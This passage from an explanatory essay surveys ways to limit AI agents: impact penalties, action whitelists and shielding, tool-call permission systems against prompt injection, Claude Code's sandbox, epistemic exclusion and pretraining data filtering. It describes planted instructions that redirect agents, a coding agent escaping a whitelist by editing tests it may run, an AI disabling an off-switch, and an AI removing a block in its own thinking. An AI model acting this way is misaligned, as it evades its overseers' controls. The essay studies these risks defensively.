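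They did not claim to have solved the problem. The exact measure compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld. Doing nothing is also not always a safe standard of comparison. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. An agent driving it would not be penalized for spilling coffee inside, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

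### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner moved in the same direction. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, cited the 2018 querying method as a whitelist, and said that they could not assume designers would be able to specify all the relevant constraints. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals it might have had. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them:

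PENALTY(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. SCALE is usually the sum of the values for doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory robot could earn 10 and 8 on two auxiliary goals if it did nothing now, but only 4 and 7 after breaking a machine. The values change by 6 and 1, so the penalty is 7, and SCALE is 10 + 8 = 18. With λ = 0.67, breaking the machine lowers the robot's reward by 0.67 × 7/18, or about 0.26.

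The auxiliary goals need not include what people really want. Breaking a machine makes many kinds of goods harder to produce, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will often keep the machine intact for the right goal too. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough in one of their gridworlds. They took this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together.

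AUP also penalises gains in ability. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more of almost any goal, so penalising only losses would not discourage it from resisting its operators.

However, comparing only one step ahead can make the penalty far too small. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996 per step, then disabling the off-switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty is then 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The full version of AUP uses a model of the world to compare outcomes several steps ahead, which captures the larger difference.

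Turner and colleagues tested the agents in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The full version of AUP passed all five. Relative reachability, in its original form, failed on the off-switch and the vase. AUP without a model of the world also disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass too if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The results therefore support those two design choices more than they support using auxiliary goals instead of reachable states. The worlds were also tiny, and the successful AUP agent had a perfect model of each one.

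### The SafeLife tests

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) is a harder test for side effects, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid, creating or destroying cells to earn reward. A careless move can set off a chain of changes that destroys patterns far away. Wainwright and Eckersley found that ordinary agents performed well at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects.

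*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to these grids, which have billions of possible states. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation, and the remaining 3.9 million steps learning its task with the AUP penalty. The paper measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cell patterns, which did not affect its task reward.

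The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells in marked areas (easy version) | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

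AUP reduced side effects in every task, though by very different amounts. Turner and colleagues also tested a simple penalty for any difference from the starting grid. Agents with this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks, where little changes by itself, but earned less reward. In the last task, new cells kept appearing whatever the agent did, and the agent with the simple penalty usually earned no reward. The case for AUP is therefore strongest in a changing world, where comparing the present with the past doesn't reliably show what the agent has done.

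AUP's results depended heavily on its settings. Increasing λ made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving entirely. Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the earlier gridworlds, but using four or eight of them in SafeLife gave results that surprised Turner and colleagues and that they did not fully understand. In the main comparison, they tested the agents in the environments used for training. They also noted that an AUP agent can still make damaging mistakes while it learns. SafeLife is much larger than the earlier toy worlds, but its cell patterns are still far simpler than a factory or a person.

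### Later doubts and a revival

In talk slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna asked whether any of these approaches could work for an AGI in the real world, and how well. She also asked whether measuring side effects was useful, or whether agents could simply learn to avoid them from human feedback. In their paper, Krakovna and colleagues had expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable, because it was unclear how well an agent could generalise from the situations where people had corrected it.

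A commenter on Turner's post had raised the related doubt that tasks such as "make money" or "win this war" inevitably have many side effects, so the AI would need a detailed model of its user's values to tell the good ones from the bad. An AI with such a model might not need a separate way to avoid side effects. Turner answered that designers may not know whether the model is right, and that an impact measure is an extra precaution in case it is wrong. This defence suits a Task AGI better than a sovereign, because a Task AGI's operators can choose tasks that need few large effects.

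Turner included both AUP studies in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But he later added a warning to his whitelisting post that he now considers it a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He thinks that in many cases reward only affects how strongly each piece of experience changes the agent during training. If so, an agent trained with an impact penalty may behave cautiously in familiar situations without aiming to keep its impact low.

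A recent method avoids this difficulty by applying the penalty each time the agent chooses an action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identified three limitations of AUP. It needs the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, it has no principled way to choose λ, and it does not guarantee how often harm will occur. They replaced the auxiliary goals with any set of overseers that can score an action, such as smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

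U(s, a) − λ_t × Σ | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |

where U is the agent's own score for the action, q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

The designers set α, the highest average loss they will accept, and η, the size of each adjustment. For example, with α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset the increase from one harmful action, a rate of one harmful action in 20.

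Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets, provided that enough caution eventually makes the agent's actions safe. In their experiments on software tasks and text-based games, violation rates were close to the chosen targets. The work extends impact penalties beyond gridworlds to systems built on language models. But the method controls only an average, and it learns from harm only after it happens. A low long-run rate of violations would not be enough for an AGI whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

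## Can an AI be limited to a list of permitted actions?

A whitelist of effects relies on the agent's model of the world, since something has to recognise that a vase has turned into shards. A separate program can enforce a whitelist of actions regardless of the agent's beliefs or goals, by checking each action before the agent carries it out and blocking any that isn't on the list. Engineers were building such lists for computers decades before Yudkowsky described a Task AGI, and developers now ship them with AI agents.

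### Permission instead of exclusion

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for systems that control which people and programs can use stored information. One principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when somebody suspects misuse.

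Another principle, which they said E. Glaser suggested in 1965, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought. If the system refuses access by default, an overlooked object stays closed, and people soon notice the mistake because legitimate work stops. If access is granted by default, the object stays open, and nobody may notice in normal use.

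They also wanted the system to check every access to every object. A list that misses one route to a file does not control access to it.

Yudkowsky's general rule from 2022 in favour of whitelisting is similar to Glaser's principle, but neither the security literature nor the alignment literature seems to connect the two.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mechanism that prevents mistakes has little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass it. They also pointed out that "prevent all unauthorised use" is a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it is hard, because someone would have to show that they had anticipated every threat. By this standard, the fact that a list reliably stops an AI's mistakes is weak evidence that it would stop an AI that looks for a way round it.

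### Shielding

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of this idea, in which the permitted actions change with the situation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a component called a shield before the agent starts to learn. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions at each step or check the actions the agent chooses and replace only the unsafe ones.

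Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To protect the valve from wear, each setting must last at least three seconds. In temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events, the designers write

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

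∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and the third does the same for a valve that has just opened.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened and could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. A filter that refused to open the valve only when the tank was full would act too late. The shield also opens the valve when the level gets too low.

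To find such limits, an algorithm treats the problem as a game. Each state of the game combines the water level with what the rule needs to remember, such as how long the valve has been open. The environment makes any move that the designers' model of it allows, and the system answers with an action. The algorithm finds the winning region W, which contains every state from which the system can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits

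{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

where δ gives the next state of the game. The tank game has 602 states, and a computer produced one version of its shield in less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the agent never breaks the rule while a shield is running, and that the shield always leaves it at least one action. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. These results hold for any learning algorithm, because the shield does not depend on how the agent works inside.

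They do depend on the model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues called this the main downside of their approach, but argued that it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the situation. The model can be coarse. For the tank, it needs only the limits on the flows, and the agent can learn about the heater for itself. But the model must include everything that the real environment might do. If a leak drained the tank faster than the model allowed, the tank could run dry even though the shield worked as designed.

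The team tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shielded agents kept to their rules, did at least as well at their tasks as unshielded agents, and in most cases learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. However, the shields had good information. The grid-world shields used exact models, and the *Seaquest* shield read the simulator's internal state, whereas the agent saw only the screen.

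*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that removes some of the labour. A single command generates the model from the environment, and users need not write or inspect it. The demonstrations are again grid worlds, one with lava beside slippery ground and one with an opponent who chases the agent. The tool can generate these models because a simulated environment is itself a program, so it cannot do the same for a real factory.

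Shielding therefore has a formal definition and toy demonstrations. It also differs from Yudkowsky's whitelists in two ways. First, the shield derives its list of permitted actions from a rule about what must never happen, so designers still have to think of each harm. Second, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. In one version of the method, when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent receives the reward as if it had chosen the safe one, so it has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe one. The shield then has to stay in place permanently, and nothing in the method gives the agent a reason to preserve it.

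### What a language-model agent may call

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a tool's name, such as `send_email`, and its arguments, such as an address and a message, and the program around the model runs the tool. Developers can therefore check actions in one place without interpreting the model's reasoning.

Much of the work on such checks responds to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps a list of permitted calls and revises it as a task proceeds. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

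1. A language model writes the first list from the user's request alone. The agent may search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This gives the agent more permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the name of the user's Slack account. The model now proposes that the agent may post only to that account. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
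4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule permits the agent to send email, so the program blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent goes on to finish the summary.

Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For instance, the agent may read emails only if it asks for the 20 most recent. The program refuses any call that matches no rule. Because planted text might also fool the model that writes the rules, a separate solver compares every new list with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P lets through. The solver checks whether

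A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

for every possible argument. If so, the new policy P′ applies automatically. If not, it needs approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, derives the steps of a task from the trusted request, so text the agent reads later cannot change them. According to Shi and colleagues, this requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and makes the agent less useful.

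A rule about arguments can still permit a harmful call. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the agent needs permission to send money, but an attacker may have planted the account number. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) therefore records the source of each sensitive argument. It blocks a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, but allows it if the user also supplied the name.

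AgentCap issues a separate signed permission for each approved call. Each permission is a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, an unforgeable ticket that proves the right to use something. In AgentCap's banking example, the permission to send money works once and expires after 30 seconds. AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused or abnormal call. Three such calls in a row lower the score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. By default, the agent loses permission to change things after the second call and all its permissions after the third.

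### Security and lost usefulness

Researchers often test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. They record how often attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes the user's task.

The table includes two more systems. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) places a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between the agent and the operating system. *APPA* (2026) controls how information flows through an agent and helps it recover when the system blocks a call.

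| System | Test | Attack success, without and with limits | Useful work with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Similar to the unprotected agent |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% and 3.9% | Similar to the unprotected agent |
| AgentCap, with GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo and InjecAgent | 0% with limits | All legitimate operations succeeded in separate controlled scenarios |
| Four-role architecture | Its own 313 cases | 98.3% and 7.7% | 11.1% false-denial rate |
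| APPA, lacking one of two recovery features | Bench-Corp | 0% with limits | 35.0% or 56.5%, depending on the missing feature |

Blocking an agent's harmful calls seems easier than letting it finish its work afterwards. Judging by the APPA figures, an agent often appears to fail when a call is refused and it gets no help finding another route. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, an older design that keeps applications apart, completed up to 34% fewer tasks, while the paper's own system, SEAgent, completed as many as an unprotected agent.

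AgentDojo may also overstate how much defences reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task that an agent could not complete under any defence, because the planted text replaces the bill the agent is supposed to pay.

The Progent experiments did not test its formal guarantee. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, so monotonic confinement had no effect. Most of the protection came from the language model's ability to write a sensible list. Its first list, left unchanged, reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, but a review doesn't protect the user if the reviewer misses a problem.

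*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make errors when they write policies by hand, and because automatic updates depend on a language model to ignore malicious instructions. The solver resolves the second problem only if someone reliably refuses bad expansions.

Some attacks use only actions that a correct list permits. An attacker might persuade a shopping agent to prefer one product over others that the user would have accepted equally, and Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, reports more worrying cases. With one model, its checks reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 46.5% to 0%, but planted instructions still diverted payments to existing payees, which the benchmark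 did not count as successful attacks. In a travel task, another model emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this.

Errors in the checking software are a separate risk. Jing's benchmark exposed four defects in his implementation, none of which design review had found.

The adversary in all these tests is mainly someone who plants text for an otherwise cooperative agent to read. The tests do not measure whether a list would stop an agent that itself searched for a permitted sequence of calls with a forbidden result. AgentCap does not rely on the model to follow its policy, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that nobody can bypass the tool interface. Their guarantee also covers only what is written in the policy, so it cannot correct a policy that permits too much.

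### Permissions in a shipped product

Claude Code, a coding agent sold by Anthropic, uses such a list. According to Anthropic, the agent's manual mode starts with permission only to read, and the agent asks before it edits files, runs tests or executes most commands. The user can approve an action once or from then on.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule requires a person to confirm, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Because the program enforces the rules rather than the model, instructions to the model can change what it attempts but not what the program allows.

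These rules work best for tools with a narrow purpose. A user can permit edits to particular files or let the web tool fetch pages from one domain. The Bash tool is harder to restrict because it runs text commands that can start almost any program on the computer. A Bash rule compares the text of a command with a pattern, but the same request can be written in many ways. For example, a rule meant to limit downloads to GitHub may match an "http" address but miss the same address with "https". Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program".

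Claude Code therefore has a second layer, which limits what a command can reach while it runs. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can touch and when it must ask for permission, and note that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for each. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes this second layer. By default, the operating system lets a sandboxed command write only inside the folder where the agent is working. No network domain is allowed in advance, and the user must approve each new one. The same limits apply to any program the command starts, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

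The sandbox covers only Bash commands. According to a University of Vermont guide, it does not govern the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which has its own permission rules. Someone who wants to keep a file private therefore has to block access through both Bash and the file-reading tool, consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every access should be checked.

Some of Claude Code's default settings are convenient but allow more access than a task needs. Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys, unless the user blocks access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, although an administrator can make it refuse to start. Anthropic says the sandbox reduces risk but isn't a complete isolation boundary.

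Action whitelists have thus reached the last stage of being put into practice, which is use in deployed systems. But most entries on these lists describe a tool or a command, and the same command can have very different effects.

### One folder and a test command

Suppose that an operator gives a coding agent two permissions:

- It may edit any file in the folder `/project`.
- It may run the command that starts the project's tests.

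The system refuses any action that is not on the list. The agent has no permission to delete files elsewhere, send a message or spend money. A coding agent could hardly have a shorter list and still be useful.

But the tests are programs stored in the folder, so the agent is allowed to edit a test file and then run the tests. The computer will execute whatever code the agent wrote, including code that deletes the operator's photographs or uploads a document, if the account running the tests has the rights to do so. The permission system records one edit and one test run. The agent could also cause harm by accident, for example by writing a careless test that empties the wrong folder when clearing temporary files.

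Monotonic confinement stops the list of permitted calls from growing without approval, but it doesn't limit the effects an agent can cause through sequences of those calls. If the list includes a call that runs code the agent can write, the agent can do nearly everything that the account running the code can do. Removing other calls from the list then makes little difference.

The operator could withdraw permission to run tests, but then the agent could not check its work. Locking the test files would not be enough, because the tests run the project's code, which it is the agent's job to edit. A shield would need a model that predicts what each edited program will do, and no algorithm can predict this for every possible program.

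A sandbox is more practical because it restricts the running program, whatever its code contains. If the tests can write only inside `/project` and have no network connection, they cannot delete the photographs or upload the document. Jing found that 30.8% of attacks still succeeded before he added an operating-system sandbox, and 7.7% succeeded afterward.

The sandbox can also block legitimate work. A test that needs to download a software package will fail until the operator allows a connection, and that connection may also carry other data. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com could let data leave the sandbox.

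The agent's effects also extend beyond the folder. If the agent does its job, people will copy the code into a product and run it on other machines, with permissions the agent never had. A whitelist of effects could in principle cover these later results, because it restricts what happens regardless of which tool causes it. But the agent would have to predict them, and Turner tested his whitelist only in small gridworlds.

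A short list of actions therefore limits effects only if none of the actions is general-purpose. Yudkowsky's theorem-proving AI comes close to meeting this condition, but he did not count its work as a pivotal act. A Task AGI that writes software or designs machines for people to build would resemble the coding agent, because most of its effects would come from running its software or building its machines.

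## Can an AI be kept from knowing or modelling a subject?

A coding agent limited to a short list of actions can still use everything it knows to find a harmful combination of those actions. Yudkowsky also considered limiting what an AI knows. For instance, an AI that cannot think about its operators cannot plan how to deceive them. But restricting knowledge is harder than restricting access to a folder, because an intelligent system can work out many facts from others.

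### The basement and the number 333

Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality. A milder version lets the AI model that part, but only with a restricted class of models that cannot reach the best possible accuracy. For the limit to be reflectively stable, the AI must also not want a better model.

In Yudkowsky's basement example, the AI must remain ignorant of the basement and still predict everything else in the world very well. Suppose, to invent some details, that the basement may contain a large freezer. A freezer raises the electricity bill, causes a hum in the kitchen above and reduces the number of shopping trips. If b stands for the contents of the basement, and nothing else connects the three observations, their joint probability is

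P(bill, hum, trips) = Σ_b P(b) P(bill | b) P(hum | b) P(trips | b)

An AI that predicts the three separately misses that a high bill, a hum and few trips tend to occur together. To capture this, it needs something equivalent to b. If its designers delete the variable named "basement", training for accuracy will favour an unnamed variable that carries the same information. Yudkowsky expected many simple solutions to fail in this way.

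His mathematical example is an AI that is very good at mathematics but never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which shows that 333 is divisible by 9 and so isn't prime. The AI would have to avoid using this test on 333. It would also need some way to avoid the answer when asked to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). Its makers would have to damage its ordinary arithmetic in many places to keep it from knowing this one fact.

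According to Arbital, nobody at the time had investigated how to make an exclusion reflectively stable. However, the argument only rules out the extreme case where the AI knows nothing about the excluded subject and predicts everything else as accurately as possible. Most practical exclusions have a purpose, such as preventing manipulation, and a partial gap in the AI's knowledge might be enough to achieve it. The designers could also accept worse predictions about related subjects.

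Domaining, from Yudkowsky's 2022 list, is less restrictive. The AI may know several subjects, but it keeps most of its searches within a single one. The same difficulty arises in a weaker form. If a search about electricity bills cannot use what the AI knows about the basement, the AI has a reason to infer the freezer again from the bills. Many tasks also need more than one subject. An AI that chooses a safe paint has to combine chemistry with some knowledge of the human body, so somebody must decide which combinations to permit. Domaining seems never to have been formally defined or tested in an experiment.

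### The behaviorist AI

The main use that Yudkowsky had in mind for epistemic exclusion was a behaviorist AI, which may model minds only in permitted detail. Arbital lists five aims for such a design:

- It should not commit "mindcrime", the mistreatment of sapient models, when it models people.
- It should not commit mindcrime in its other internal processes.
- It should not model distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, whose imagined threats might influence it.
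- It should not manipulate its programmers.
- It should find self-improvement somewhat harder.

The page describes two ways to build it. In one, an AI with a clean design, possibly able to modify itself, detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and sends that problem to a special class of permitted models. This would require several things that nobody has.

The AI would need a test that recognises computations that are certainly not people. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and leave no loopholes, yet pass enough harmless computations for the AI to keep thinking. Another version of the test would have to cover every subprogram and every change the AI might make to itself. The designers would also need a class of models of people that were clearly not sapient, and a reliable way to detect when the AI was modelling a person.

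That last requirement includes modelling anything that people partly affect. On Earth this covers prices, traffic, the weather and most written text, so leaving out people would affect far more of the AI's model than leaving out the basement under your house. The programmers might be an exception, in that the AI could have a better model of some of their intentions, as long as it was not good enough to manipulate them. Arbital described distant civilisations as an easier case, because nobody has seen any aliens and leaving them out should not damage the AI's model of anything else.

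The other route is a KANSI design, whose makers know and monitor every class of model it uses. Its models of people would be limited from the start, and its makers would then have to stop it from creating better ones elsewhere, such as in a second AI. People might also review each new subject before the AI could think about it, and never approve "strategies for manipulating programmers". This could provide most of the protection needed if the AI never bypassed this approval step, even by accident. But the reviewers would have to stay vigilant, and they could not keep up if the AI tried to open a new subject about human minds every second.

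In a comment on Arbital, Christiano said he thought the idea was so unlikely to matter that researchers should leave it until they ran out of urgent problems. One of his objections, as with KANSI, was that people would not accept so large a loss of usefulness without unusual coordination. For this idea to matter, he thought, every reasonable approach to controlling AI would also have to fail.

He also doubted that the limit makes the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people. He called such a fault a "super scary bug" that would probably cause harm in some other way. On this view, a behaviorist limit would hide one symptom of the bug and leave the bug in place.

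### Why an AI without human models might be easier to check

One reply to Christiano is that knowledge of people can make ordinary mistakes harder to catch, even in an AI with no hostile aims. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of an AGI that designs a transport system for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable. The developers have less reason to trust the designs if the AGI has a model of human approval, because it may have found designs that people like instead of designs that work.

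The argument can take the form of Bayes' rule:

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) P(good) / P(looks good)

Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's candidate designs are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about its reviewers, they might approve the 5% of its bad designs that happen to look good, and an approved design is good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. If the AI has learned what reviewers like, they might approve 60% of its bad designs, and the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Approval is weaker evidence in the second case, even though the reviewers are equally careful.

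Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the student knows the subject. They admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. Developers still reject or repair systems whose designs look wrong, which also selects for designs that fool reviewers. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because the system does not apply it every time it searches for an answer.

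They also considered mistakes in the code, including the flipped sign that Yudkowsky's 2022 list guards against. An AI that mistakenly pursues a goal without limit seems less dangerous if the goal concerns puzzles rather than human preferences. An AI that accurately represents human values also gives outsiders something to threaten, and a good model of people is close to being a tool for manipulating them.

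Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that avoiding human models has large drawbacks. They shared Christiano's concern that an AI may need a good model of people to carry out complicated instructions. A transport system is for people, so it is hard to specify one without referring to them, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Even if an AI without human models solved a technical problem such as building objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to use that ability to bring about a good future. Kumar and Garrabrant presented their arguments as reasons for caution and more research, not as decisive. They wanted developers to decide early in a design whether to include human models, which they thought should be either very good or absent.

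### Excluding the AI itself, or distant minds

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed an AI that does not model itself. The system would learn to predict missing pieces of data from the internet. It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project, but its model of the world would not identify that project as "me". People could ask it for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years, and then test the cure themselves. A system that does not know it has outputs would have no reason to choose them for their effect on the reader.

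A commenter agreed that a self-unaware system would probably be safer but thought nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it knows about its own effects, so training it to predict accurately may teach it about itself. This is the basement argument applied to the AI. Byrnes conceded that one of his examples of a self-unaware system might not be one. He still hoped to block the system's access to its internal workings, so that it would not know, for example, that it had just written a 0 somewhere in its memory. He saw this as a hardware and software design problem, which might be easier than removing every trace of the system from its data.

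Another commenter had tried removing traces from data at a former employer, which sold information about advertising. The company stripped personal details from its records well enough to meet the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow a customer's identity down to about three people on average.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum post, challenges the case that Arbital considered easier. In its scenario, people build a limited superintelligence that cannot think about distant superintelligences. The AI reads a science-fiction story about characters who do not know who they are really dealing with, and starts to wonder about its own makers. It then notices the block in its thinking. Its makers may have put the block there to protect it, but an alien superintelligence that had already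 manipulated it might want the same block. The AI removes the block to check, and its makers no longer control how it defends itself.

The post concludes that designers should instead make the AI robust against such manipulation. This comparison is weak, because the author admits having "no idea how to do this" and offers only one scenario. The scenario also assumes an AI that reads widely and can rewrite itself, which a KANSI design would forbid. The more useful point is that leaving aliens out of the data does not make the exclusion stable, because noticing a gap may itself give an AI a reason to investigate it.

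### Deleting a subject before training

Developers of language models have tried a simpler kind of exclusion, deleting text about a subject before pretraining. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text, so it may never learn a subject removed beforehand. Developers usually do this to stop people from misusing the model, not to keep an AI from planning against its operators, but the experiments test whether a gap in knowledge lasts.

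Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used this method at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model gave each document a score for harmfulness, and the team deleted every document above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data of equal size. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the reduction in knowledge above chance was

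(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or harmless natural science. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the test was not very informative. Defining the subject was also difficult. A larger model was best at recognising harmful documents in a synthetic test, but when the team used it as a second check, the filtered model's score on the dangerous questions rose slightly.

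In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, aiming to keep them from learning biology relevant to weapons, and then tried to put that knowledge back. They tested what the models knew with harmless questions on related topics. A language model extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version, used in the last stage of training, sent such documents to a classifier that could keep the harmless ones. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

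The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When the team scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can compare the answers and guess. In the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

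To test how long the filtered models would stay ignorant of the forbidden subject, O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on text about it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models given existing safeguards after pretraining. The team acknowledged that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They thought an attacker's main obstacle might be getting good training text, and the benchmark they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

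A method that took far less effort also worked. The team gave the filtered models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answers, and the models answered well. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution and predicted that even aggressive filtering would stop working as models become more capable.

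O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this weakness could be useful, because the provider of a filtered model could keep the missing facts in a database and connect it only for trusted users. That would come closer to domaining than anything else in these experiments, because people would decide when the model may look up a subject.

### Filtering words instead of documents

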